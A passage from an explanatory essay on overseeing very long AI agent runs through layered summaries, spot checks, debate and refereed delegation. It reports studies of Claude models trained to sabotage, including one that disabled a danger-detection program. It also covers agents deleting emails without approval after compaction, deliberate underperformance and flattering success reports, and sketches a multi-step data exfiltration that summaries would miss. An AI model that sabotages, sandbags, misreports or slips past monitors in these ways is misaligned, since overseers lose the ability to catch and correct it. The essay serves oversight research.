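A segment of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words, so reading one in full takes 45 to 90 minutes. Eight segments take 6 to 12 hours, and 320 take 6 to 12 working weeks. The supervisor's workload stays constant only if the evaluators' false-alarm rate falls in inverse proportion to the task's length. To keep the number of false alarms at eight in the longer run, the evaluators would have to cut that rate from 1% to 0.025%.

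Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. In *ReplayRCA*, live supervisors raised false alarms in 8% of the successful runs by three weaker agents and 18% of those by a stronger one. At 8% per segment, the billing run would produce 64 false alarms. This comparison is rough because the *ReplayRCA* rates are for whole runs of a different kind, not for segments.

Extra layers can also help here. If reviewers in the additional layer reject 39 of every 40 false alarms, the 320 alarms fall back to eight. If every added layer does equally well, the load stays the same at any task length. But these reviewers have to reject false alarms that earlier reviewers found convincing, which is hard if their errors are correlated, and they also have to keep the real findings. Anthropic's second stage discarded slightly fewer than 39 of every 40 flags from one monitor and still missed two real incidents.

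The number of real faults also grows with task length. If 3 of the 800 segments in the billing run are faulty, a run 40 times longer at the same fault rate has 120 faulty segments. A good filter will not remove these faults, but a summary can group them. If all 120 involve disabled tests, the supervisor can read one line with a list attached and make one decision. If they are 120 unrelated problems, 10,000 tokens leave about 83 for each, with no room for anything else.

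Too many alarms can also make people review less carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing work faster than people can review it. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go unnoticed long before anything fails. But there is little direct evidence from long runs. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made the finished work easier to review.

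### What random checks can find

If one of the 800 billing segments is faulty, a supervisor who reads 20 at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it. If eight are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is about 18%. In the run of 32,000 segments, a supervisor who reads 20 has only a 0.06% chance of finding a single faulty segment, and would have to read 800 to bring the chance back to 2.5%.

Random checks work much better for estimating how common faults are. If 300 randomly chosen segments contain no faults, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all segments are faulty, because if 1% were faulty, a sample of that size would contain no faults only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The sample size needed hardly depends on the length of the run. But 1% of the longer run is 320 segments, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a few faults can do.

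*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how a verifier can check a long computation that relies on many outside answers, such as human judgments. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of those answers never changes the result. For robust computations, the verifier can question a single untrusted model and spot-check some of the answers. In one of the paper's protocols, the number of answers to check is proportional to 1/ε and does not grow with the total number of answers the computation uses.

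This saving can disappear when a task isn't robust. If the result can depend on every answer being right, the verifier may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no method can achieve this saving for every computation. They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Some of the work in the billing run can be sampled, but some needs a full check. If the agent writes thousands of code comments, a few poor ones do little harm, and a random sample gives a fair idea of the rest. But one command that deletes customer records can ruin the whole migration, so a program should search the transcript for every deletion command, and an evaluator or a person should check each one.

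### Faults that span two segments

Some problems appear only when someone compares two segments. With n segments there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 319,600 for the billing run and about 512 million for the longer run. Reading every pair of billing segments in full would take 12.8 billion tokens and cost about $128,000. The longer run would cost about 1,600 times as much.

A summarising model receives 40 reports, so it can compare many pairs at once. If the groups follow the order of the run, segments 412 and 430 both fall in the group from 401 to 440, and one model receives both reports about the tax test. Segments 440 and 441, however, fall in different groups. The 20 groups cover 15,600 pairs, or about 5% of the total. In the longer run, groups of 40 cover only about 0.1%. Models in higher layers can connect some of the remaining pairs, but only if the summaries retain the relevant details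 until one model receives both.

Records with fixed fields avoid most of this work because a program can match them by sorting, which takes an amount of work that grows only slightly faster than the number of entries. Matching fields doesn't reveal interactions that no field covers, such as two edits to different modules that are each correct but together charge a customer twice. Finding those may still require comparing segments pair by pair or running the finished software on realistic cases.

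### Settling a dispute by bisection

Computer scientists have proved that a referee can settle disputes about very long computations by checking very little of the work. In *refereed delegation*, a client pays several contractors to run the same program. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) gives a method that guarantees the right answer if at least one contractor is honest, and the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the computation.

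Suppose two contractors run a program of 16 million steps and report different answers, though they agree on the starting point. The referee asks each for the state of the computation after 8 million steps. If the states differ, the contractors first diverged in the first half; otherwise, they diverged later. Each further question halves the stretch in dispute, so 24 questions narrow it to one step, which the referee runs to see who is wrong. A program 40 times longer needs only 30 questions. The contractors can send a short digital fingerprint of each state, so the referee does not have to read the states.

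*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. The referee finds the training step where the contractors diverged, then the first operation within it that gave different results, and reruns only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. However, at least two contractors have to do the full computation, and Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the computing resources needed to run the program once. A cryptographic proof needs only one contractor, but producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

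The method also requires honest contractors to get exactly the same result. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different chips often use different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip use the same order, which added about 60% to the cost of running a small Llama model. If every contractor is dishonest, the referee can still accept a wrong answer.

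Other versions of refereed delegation change the number of contractors or their motives. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a method for more than two contractors. The referee repeats the search, eliminating those who fail each check, until all who remain agree. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) replace the honest contractor with two who each want to maximise their own payoff, and design the payments so that both do best by reporting honestly. The client needs very little computing power and in the end does not have to verify anything.

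A supervisor who has only summaries cannot locate an error by bisection, because there is no exact state that two agents doing the same task should both have reached after, say, 8 million tokens. Two agents who migrate the billing software will make different edits from the start, and both versions may be good. Two evaluators can also describe the same segment differently without either being wrong.

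Bisection works for parts of the task that a computer can repeat. Suppose the company saves a working copy of the new software after each segment, and the final copy gives the wrong total for an old invoice. The supervisor can run the middle copy, see whether the total is already wrong, and keep halving the range of segments that could have caused the error. Finding the segment takes at most ten runs among 800 segments and 15 among 32,000. This works only if the company knows the correct total and the error remains in every copy after it first appears.

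### Why one mistake can settle a debate

Refereed delegation requires a program with exact steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends the idea to tasks in which some steps need human judgment. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

In the simplest version of debate, one model writes out every step of its work, and an opposing model points to a step it says is wrong. A human judge checks only that step. If the honest side can always find a real mistake, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the work is.

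In their 2026 debate paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count how much the judge has to read. They treat the work as a circuit of simple logical operations. The judge reads the location of the supposed mistake and three values, which takes log₂(N) + 3 bits for N operations, or about 27 bits for 16 million operations and about 33 for 640 million. They also prove that any problem a debate can decide efficiently needs only a logarithmic number of bits from the judge. But the debaters' record is as long as the computation, so the total cost still grows in proportion to length.

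The guarantee requires much more work when human judgments vary. In the 2023 paper's example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out a study it considers flawed. It must estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the opposing model objects, many people judge the study, and the first model wins if close to 75% of them agree with it.

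The number of judgments needed depends on K, a measure of how much small errors in these probabilities can change the final result. If K stays constant as the task grows, the number of judgments also stays constant, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments. The proof concerns how the number grows, and a practical version would have to use far fewer. For a fragile task, K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the method saves nothing. The method therefore needs tasks that tolerate small errors, which is similar to the robustness that Chen and colleagues need for spot checks.

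The 2023 proof also requires a written argument that people could check in full given enough time, and an honest debater who can predict those people's judgments. Chen and colleagues doubt that two debaters will always have equal ability or that one will be truthful.

No one challenges evaluators who only summarise, but the billing company could add a second evaluator that gets credit for every important fault the first one missed. The supervisor would then read only the passages where the two disagreed. This would roughly double the evaluators' cost, and faults that both missed would still get through.

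A debate is also easier to settle because its question has a yes-or-no answer. If one model claims that every step is correct, a single proven mistake refutes the claim. A run of 16 million tokens will almost certainly contain mistakes, and the billing supervisor needs to know which ones matter and what to do about them, so finding one does not end the work.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) obtain an even stronger result by assuming that one of two advisers never makes a false report. A verifier has to choose the more accurate of two AI models, but finding the true answer to any question requires an expensive experiment, so the advisers report the answers. If they disagree anywhere, the verifier does one experiment on a disputed question, sees which adviser was right, and accepts all of that adviser's other answers. With only one adviser, the same precision would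 require experiments on almost every possible question.

This shortcut would be risky with ordinary evaluators. The supervisor learns something about two evaluators when one is right about segment 412 and the other is wrong, but either could still be wrong about segment 600. The advisers may also have to do far more work than the verifier, and in the most general case their work grows exponentially.

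### Learning from judgments of short pieces

The proofs about debate still require someone to find the faulty step. Another approach is to divide the task into pieces short enough for a person to judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested this in discussing hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent gives parts of a task to sub-agents and rewards them for completing them. The sub-agents can divide their work in the same way.

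Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions people can oversee a long output by judging shorter parts of it. They assume that people can reliably judge only outputs below a certain length. A high-level policy (a rule for choosing actions) sets a series of goals, and low-level policies carry them out. For an essay, the high-level policy chooses the arguments and the low-level policies write them up, so nobody has to score the whole essay at once.

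When people can give each piece a numerical score, judging the low-level work is enough, and errors in the pieces add up rather than multiply. The *regret*, the total shortfall compared with the best policy of this kind, grows more slowly than the number of training attempts. With one standard learning method, it grows roughly with the square root of that number, so four times as many attempts roughly halve the average shortfall per attempt.

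Yan and Lipton get this result by giving each low-level policy a large reward for reaching its goal. Without that reward, a policy could score well on its own piece but leave the next policy in a position where it cannot succeed. They also assume that every goal is reachable and that someone has chosen sensible goals. If the goals are poor, the learned policy can only be the best way of pursuing them.

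Scores may not be available, because people often find it easier to say which of two pieces of work is better than to score each one. Yan and Lipton show that without scores, low-level comparisons are not always enough. A reviewer may know which of two versions of the tax module is better without knowing whether the agent should have worked on the tax module first, so someone also has to compare the high-level plans.

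Those comparisons are easier if the reviewer assumes the agent will carry out every part perfectly, but the agent then learns more slowly. It needs about 16 times as many low-level comparisons to halve the part of the error that comes from low-level feedback, compared with about four times as many if the reviewer knows how well the agent currently does each part. A good summary could provide that knowledge, but it would need updating as the agent improved.

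The proof has only two levels, which limits how short the pieces can be. A run of 16 million steps could be split into 4,000 goals of 4,000 steps each. With 640 million steps, the longest piece would be at least about 25,000 steps. Keeping pieces the same length as runs get longer would require more levels.

The result is also about training an agent over many attempts, and it does not guarantee that a supervisor will find the faults in one finished run. The billing segments don't meet its conditions either, because a program cuts them every 20,000 tokens, wherever the agent is in its work. The company could come closer to meeting them by giving the agent milestones with testable results, such as "the tax module gives the same totals as the old software". Evaluators could then judge each segment by whether it reached its milestone and left the software in a good state for the next segment.

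### The same trade-off in firms

Large firms face a similar problem, since no chief executive can read everything employees produce. If the cost of managers rose only in proportion to a firm's size, that cost would not explain why firms stop growing, so economists have looked for other limits.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control loss limits firm size. At each level, subordinates carry out only part of what their managers intend, and the losses accumulate. If each level preserves 90% of the intent, 81% remains after two levels and 73% after three. A hierarchy of summaries can also lose findings at each level. Since a run 40 times longer adds only one level, this loss may grow slowly with task length, provided each level is reliable.

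Calvo and a co-author found that control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. If they can tell, the number of levels of management may matter. By analogy, a supervisor should choose random checks that the task agent cannot predict. But the model is about how employees respond to monitoring, and an agent will make honest mistakes whether or not it expects a check.

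Delay is another limit on oversight. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) models managers as information processors with limited capacity, and measures a firm's efficiency by how many processors it needs and how long it takes to act on new information. Using more processors in parallel can reduce the delay, but costs more. Shlegeris raised the same problem for AI in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, noting that agents may have to sit idle until someone reviews a dangerous action.

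Delay can grow much faster than the number of layers. Suppose the billing run takes four days, so the agent finishes a segment about every seven minutes. A group of 40 segments then takes almost five hours. If the summarising model waits for the whole group, the supervisor will not hear about a fault in the group's first segment until the group is finished. Each new layer multiplies the wait by 40, so in a longer run at the same pace, a summary in the next layer covers 1,600 segments, or eight days of work.

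*Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) lists this effect among the disadvantages of size, because slow processing crowds out recent information. Larger organisations also have advantages, such as sharing information and spreading risks. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that hierarchies still have a maximum useful size, beyond which the top office's work is worth less than it costs. The best size is smaller when conditions change faster.

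These models also help in choosing b, the number of reports in each group. With b = 10, the billing run needs three layers and the supervisor starts with only 4,000 tokens, but each finding could be lost in another round of summarising. With b = 800, the supervisor gets all 400,000 tokens of reports directly. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* finds that a firm minimises the combined cost of wages and delay by giving managers at lower levels more subordinates than those near the top. The difference shrinks as saving time becomes more important than saving wages. For the billing run, this might mean large groups of segment reports and smaller groups above them, although AI models do not differ in pay as managers do.

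A few hours' delay may not matter for a review after the run has finished. During the run, the company could have the models issue partial summaries every half hour, which would use more computation and interrupt the supervisor more often. Even half an hour is too long for an action such as sending invoices, so the evaluator should be able to alert the supervisor directly and hold the invoices until someone replies.

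## How evidence is lost before it reaches the supervisor

Urgent alerts can bypass the summaries, but most findings reach the supervisor only through them. In a blind audit that Treutlein and colleagues reported in January 2026, evaluators found clear evidence of sabotage, but the overall reports exposed only one of three saboteurs.

The researchers had trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, and added two harmless models for comparison. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did. One of them, told to repair a crashing program that scans AI output for signs of danger, rewrote the program's detection functions so that they never found anything. An auditing agent tested all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions.

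Summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the overall reports. The researchers had trained that one to do as much damage as possible. The other two had learned from examples of subtler sabotage, though they still sometimes acted openly or wrote down their intention. The overall reports on these two did not identify them as saboteurs, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models.

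A researcher who did not know which models were which classified all five correctly within the two-hour limit. They found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. High scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour were especially useful.

### Rare strong evidence and common weak evidence

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that many milder oddities obscured the sabotage. Suppose, for example, that evaluators score 1,000 transcripts from 1 to 10 for suspicion. Most scores are near 3, with a standard deviation of 2, but ten transcripts contain open sabotage and score 10. Those ten raise the average by only 0.07, and the average scores of two identical models would often differ by that much by chance. Counting the transcripts that scored 10 would reveal the difference.

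The average would be a better guide if ordinary scores varied less. With a standard deviation of 0.5, chance would rarely produce a difference of 0.07. But the harmless models in the audit were unusually erratic, and one of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated audit would have succeeded without a person if they had compared the saboteurs with the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaves better. The harmless models also scored worse than the production version, though, so that comparison could have made them look suspicious too.

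The billing run is probably closer to the erratic case. A transcript of 16 million tokens will contain many failed commands and clumsy edits, and a summary of typical behavior will mostly describe those.

One remedy is to send the supervisor the most serious findings as well as the average. A program could sort the 800 segment reports by severity and attach the top ten, unaltered, to the supervisor's summary. Because the program copies the reports, the number of summary layers in between does not matter. The audit supports this remedy, since the researcher succeeded by working through a list of that kind. But it was only one audit, and the researcher knew to look for saboteurs.

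A list of the worst findings can also mislead the supervisor. At the 1% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, nearly every run's list will have something alarming at the top, so it helps to know how many serious flags a sound run usually produces.

### How losses add up

Information theory sets a limit on what any summary can contain. Let A be the answer to a question about the run, such as whether the tax test still fails. Let X be the transcript and Z a summary made from it. The mutual information I(A; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies a standard result, the data processing inequality, to stored summaries:

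I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

A summary can't hold more information about the answer than its source. *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (2026) extends this to a stack of summaries, where each layer holds no more than the one below. If an evaluator leaves a failing test out of a report, a more capable summariser higher up can't recover it from that report. The limit applies only when each layer is made solely from the layer below, so a summariser that can reopen the transcript can still find the missing test.

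A particular finding can still survive every layer despite the inequality. Whether the tax test still fails is a yes-or-no question, and one short line can carry the answer through any number of layers. *MaxIM* (2026) proves a related result for agents that keep updating a summary of their own work. Under certain assumptions, if each update loses at most ε of the relevant information, t updates lose at most tε. If the summary has room for everything that bears on the question, there is also a way to update it that loses nothing.

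For a rough estimate, suppose each layer keeps a finding with probability q, independently of the others. The finding then survives L layers with probability

q^L.

Losses compound across layers, as with control loss in firms. If each layer passes on 90% of the findings it receives (q = 0.9), 73% remain after three layers. For 95% to remain, each layer would have to pass on more than 98%. The evaluator also has to notice a fault before it can report it. If it notices 70% of faults and q is 0.9, the supervisor hears about only 51% of them after three layers, even though each step looks fairly reliable.

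An experiment on a related kind of summary provides a check on the formula. When an agent's context window is nearly full, its software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from that summary, a process developers call compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked three rules through repeated compactions while agents rebuilt existing programs. The rules, which appeared only in the first message, prohibited copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting a wrapper around the original.

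The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, so it kept each rule about 69% of the time. If that rate applied at every step, only 0.08 rules would remain after ten compactions. About 1.07 actually remained after ten and 0.35 after thirty, so assuming a constant rate greatly overestimated the loss over a long chain.

A likely reason is that q varies. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73. Information that is easy to lose disappears in the early layers, and what remains tends to survive the later ones. For example, if half of all findings always survive and the other half survive each layer 80% of the time, the first layer keeps 90% overall. Three layers keep 76%, close to the 73% the simple formula gives, but the gap widens with every further layer. The formula is good enough for the two layers in the billing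 run or the three in a run 40 times longer.

The number of rewrites also matters. In the billing run, a finding goes through two rounds of summarising. If a single monitor instead rewrote a running summary after every segment, it would rewrite a finding from the first segment 799 times. Even with a 99.9% chance of surviving each rewrite, the finding would reach the end only 45% of the time. *ConCise* (2026), which concerns systems that search documents in several rounds, recommends adding each new conclusion to a record and never rewriting the old ones. This preserves early facts, though the record gets longer with each round.

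### Rules and exceptions disappear first

Summaries lose some kinds of detail more easily than others. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) observes that compression tends to discard exact values, edge cases and exceptions before general patterns. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* adds negations and rejected options to the details at risk. Many oversight findings take one of these forms, such as the negation "the agent did not rerun the test" or the exception "all modules pass except tax."

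Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a summarizing model keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without knowing a rule, but it may then break the rule.

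In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when the user merely told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

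Shorter summaries also tend to lose more information. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still obeyed workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, after a model had summarised their history. As the limit on the summary fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Agents never broke a rule that the summary preserved, but broke 38% of those it omitted. In one comparison of summarising models, agents broke the rules in 7–13% of cases when GLM-5.1 had written the summary, and in 33–93% when DeepSeek or Claude had.

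Telling the summariser to keep the rules is only a partial remedy. The summariser in Salle and colleagues' experiment already had instructions to keep constraints that should persist. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically for such constraints, but on long chats it still kept fewer than 40% of them. When they had a separate extractor copy the constraints into their own record and attached that record to the summary, it kept more than 90% in all three of their settings, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. Chen reinserted the rules after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to zero.

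These experiments tested instructions given to an agent, so the exact rates may not apply to evaluators' findings about one. But they are another reason for the billing company to give the evaluators and the supervisor the original rules, because the task agent may have lost some of them partway through the run. They also suggest keeping serious findings in a separate record that no summariser rewrites.

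### Requirements that become remarks

A summary can mention a problem without conveying that work must stop because of it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks. In one, an agent has to send a summary to an outside company before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewer correctly identifies this as a reason to stop. The next document still mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that can follow later, and the agent that reads it asks to send the summary.

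Sun and colleagues describe a *blocker*, a problem that must stop an action, with four fields:

- the stop status, which says that the action may not go ahead
- the condition that nobody has met yet
- the person or group with the authority to resolve it
- a safe fallback in the meantime

For the billing software, a complete description of a blocker could read: "Do not launch. The test of sales-tax rounding still fails. Only the finance director can approve an exception. Keep sending invoices from the old system." A careless summarizer might shorten this to "Finance still needs to look at tax rounding", which sounds like a routine task that can wait.

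In the main experiment, the reviewer had identified every blocker correctly before the handoff. Blockers passed on directly always kept their force. Compression over several steps weakened or removed ("deactivated") them in 97.2% of cases, and the agent then chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Passing responsibility for the approval to the next agent deactivated fewer blockers (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). The rate of deactivation therefore does not reliably predict how much harm will follow.

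The 97.2% figure does not isolate the effect of extra layers, because Sun and colleagues changed the wording and format along with the number of steps, and a single model response simulated the whole sequence. Results also varied widely between models. In a check on seven further model configurations, deactivation across all conditions ranged from 2.9% for GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning to 64.7% for GLM-4.5-Air.

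In a separate experiment, researchers tested whether restoring the lost information would help. They ran each of 64 damaged handoffs through two set-ups. Without repair, the agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time and recognised the blocker 6.2% of the time. With all four fields restored, it never chose a forbidden action and recognised the blocker 99.2% of the time.

They also tried restoring one field at a time, using newly written handoffs for each version:

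| Fields restored | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Unmet condition only | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority only | 21.9% |
| Safe fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

The stop status was enough to prevent forbidden actions, while a description of the problem hardly helped. This is partly because the agent's instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative, to obey an explicit blocker and not to stop for a mere caveat. A human supervisor might well ask about a missing approval even without a label. The tasks were also synthetic, with a short list of possible actions. Still, a fixed stop label takes little effort to add, and a program can copy it from layer to layer without a model rewriting it.

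A model that compresses a record can damage it even when the format includes every field. In one test, compression within a fixed format still deactivated 27.8% of blockers, most often by losing track of the responsible authority, though no forbidden actions followed. In another, a reminder to check authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. A company that checks only whether the final decision was right could therefore miss a serious weakness in its summaries, and the next person to use the record might not get a reminder.

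Repeated reassurance can also weaken a blocker. When the material before the handoff kept describing the risk as low, 76.4% of blockers lost their force and 33.3% of the resulting actions were forbidden. In the matching condition, where the evidence against that view stayed visible, every blocker kept its force. This supports keeping dissent in the summary. But the matching condition also passed on the original blocker directly, so the result shows that dissent helps when it gets through, not that a summariser would preserve it.

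### Exact details and false statements

Some details, such as field names, are useless unless every character is right. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses. One agent talks to the customer, and a second writes the code, seeing only what the first has written for it. The finished program receives files in a field named "file_data". In one case, the first agent wrote only that the document text would be "whatever is in the input". The second guessed several other field names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

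Srivastava and colleagues traced this kind of loss in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). It could matter only in the 126 builds that had to read attached files, and all 29 were among them, a rate of 23%. In the contract-review task, builds with the loss scored an average of 0.18, and the rest averaged 0.44. The rates are a minimum for lost context in general, because the researchers could check for an exact field name but not for most other omissions.

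The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the field name in 18 builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight of 18. Better summarisers may therefore need fewer safeguards. The set-up matters too. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost the name in four of 18 builds, but never failed to read attachments in their makers' own coding tools, where the agent that writes the code can read the specification itself. Srivastava and colleagues plan to pass the specification along as a file. Although these handoffs carried instructions down to a worker and evaluators' reports go up to a supervisor, the same precaution applies. A program should copy test names, invoice numbers and segment numbers exactly, so that no model can paraphrase them.

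Information can also arrive distorted. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs from teams of agents and classified the errors in their messages to one another. Missing details accounted for 29.1% of the errors. A larger share, 36.8%, were wrong results that the next agent accepted as true. In another 27.3%, agents used words or names inconsistently, as when two evaluators give the same tax test different names. The remaining 6.8% arose because an agent received work it was poorly suited to.

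Lin and colleagues trained a small model to monitor each handoff and generate a brief question when something looked unclear. Accuracy rose by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks, with less than 10% extra delay and cost. The gain is modest, but the method could suit a summariser that receives two conflicting reports about the tax test, since the summariser could send the evaluators a question before writing its summary.

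Without such a mechanism, agents may not check at all. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. They found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. Some final reports listed a document as "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. In the billing run, a line such as "no test results available" could likewise mean only that an evaluator did not look for them.

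Some facts also appeared in messages but never reached the final record. In an exercise about a security incident, an agent named the right computer in its written account but entered a different one in the field that counted. Fixed fields can therefore be wrong even when the text is right, and a program that compares the two could catch some mistakes. The agents in this study sometimes had conflicting interests, and evaluators working for one company should not, but the failure to check also appeared in cooperative tasks.

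### Citations and missing findings

Adding citations to a summary does not necessarily make it more accurate, so their benefit depends on someone following them. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tested several ways of merging summaries of parts of a long document. On a collection of legal documents, ordinary merging scored 57.5 for factual precision, which falls when a summary contains unsupported claims, and 41.5 for factual recall, which falls when it omits important facts. With citations, precision was 54.9 and recall was 41.6.

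Another approach is to give the summariser some of the original text again. *SPD-RAG* (2026) does this because earlier work found that merging summaries in layers can amplify invented details. The evidence is mixed. In the same legal test, a method that replaced the intermediate summaries with retrieved source passages had a precision of 57.1, almost the same as ordinary merging, but its recall was lower, at 35.6. The retrieved passages may have missed facts that the summaries contained. For the billing run, attaching the original passage to each serious finding and keeping the summary would probably be safer.

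Neither method reveals what a summary has left out. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for reading large collections of documents, compares the extracted findings with the finished summary and puts back any that are missing, which it calls orphans. The number of orphans stayed high on every pass and tended to rise, partly because the check is designed to report too many rather than too few. The system also rewrote its summaries from scratch on each pass, so it could lose the same findings again.

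The billing company could do this more simply by numbering each finding. After every round of summarising, a program would list the serious findings whose numbers were missing from the summary, and the summariser would have to restore each one or explain leaving it out. The company could also use these lists to estimate q for its own summaries. A summary can keep a finding's number but understate the finding, so someone should still compare a sample of the findings with the original reports.

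### Harm spread over many segments

All these remedies work best when at least one report contains a recognisable fault. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 agent transcripts for testing safety monitors, starts from the observation that agents' risks seldom appear in a single response and usually develop over several steps. A monitor that judges each step separately cannot detect this build-up. According to *TRACE* (2026), monitors that look at longer stretches have to pick out rare warning signs from long, noisy transcripts without reducing those transcripts to brittle summaries.

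Sometimes the warning sign is a small fault that occurs too often. Suppose a careful agent skips a check in 5% of segments and a careless one does so in 10%, and one agent in ten is careless. One skipped check raises the probability that the agent is careless from 10% to only 18%. An evaluator who sees it would reasonably call it minor and might leave it out of the report. But over 800 segments, a careful agent would skip about 40 checks and a careless one about 80. If the skipped checks are independent, the careful agent's total would usually vary by only about six, so the full count would show which kind of agent it was. Nobody will see that count if every evaluator leaves out the skipped check it found.

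Here, the supervisor needs summaries that combine evidence across segments. *RGMem* (2025), a proposal for how agents could store memories, proves a simple version of this. Suppose three observations each have a 70% chance of correctly showing whether an agent is careless, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right 78% of the time. One observation carries about 0.12 bits of information about the agent, while the majority verdict carries about 0.25. The verdict still contains no more information than the three observations together, as the data processing inequality requires, but it fits more of that information into the space of one observation. A combined report on hundreds of clicks can expose a click farm in the same way.

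Summarizing filters out isolated observations as noise. This can remove mistakes, but it can also remove the only transcript in which a model admits to sabotage. The supervisor therefore needs counts and averages to detect weak signs that are common, and separate copies of the most serious findings so that strong but rare signs are not lost.

A harder case is a series of different steps, each harmless on its own. Suppose the billing agent creates a test account in segment 90, lets it read invoices in segment 260, schedules a nightly export in segment 500 and changes the export's destination in segment 710. Together, these steps send customer data outside the company. No sign repeats, so counting doesn't help, and none of the four steps would appear on a list of the most serious findings.

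To recognise the problem, one reader has to see all four steps. If each step survives a layer of summaries with probability 0.9, all four survive two layers only 43% of the time and three layers only 28%. The real chances are probably lower, because a summariser has no reason to keep a step that looks routine. The evaluators also have to report all four steps first.

The most promising remedy is a ledger that lists every new account, permission change and data transfer, whether or not it looks suspicious. If a program grouped the entries by account, the four steps would appear together, and a model or person could ask what they achieve in combination. Ledger tests by Yang and colleagues partly support this, though their runs were far shorter.

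Some harm may not appear even in a complete list of events. Treutlein and colleagues say it would be much harder to catch a model that only works slightly worse than it could, because each failure would look like an honest mistake. An auditor might have to measure the model's average performance over many tasks, and the researchers had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively. The billing company could compare the agent's error rate with its rate on similar earlier projects, but the comparison would show nothing unusual if the agent had been underperforming on those too.

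## When agents or evaluators have reason to mislead the supervisor

Most of the losses described so far can be explained as honest mistakes, such as a summariser dropping a failing test to save space. Safeguards against such mistakes may not be enough if training has given the task agent or the evaluators a reason to make the work look better than it is.

### Honest mistakes and misleading reports

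Suppose the billing agent's final report says that all tests pass, although one is still switched off. The agent may have lost track of that test, or it may have learned in training that people approve of reports of success. One false statement rarely shows which explanation is right, but many together can. Suppose evaluators find 20 errors in the agent's reports, and 18 of them make the work look better than it is. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if errors were equally likely in both directions, 18 or more would favour the work in only about 2 of every 10,000 sets of 20. The pattern wouldn't prove intent, but the supervisor would know to check favourable claims first.

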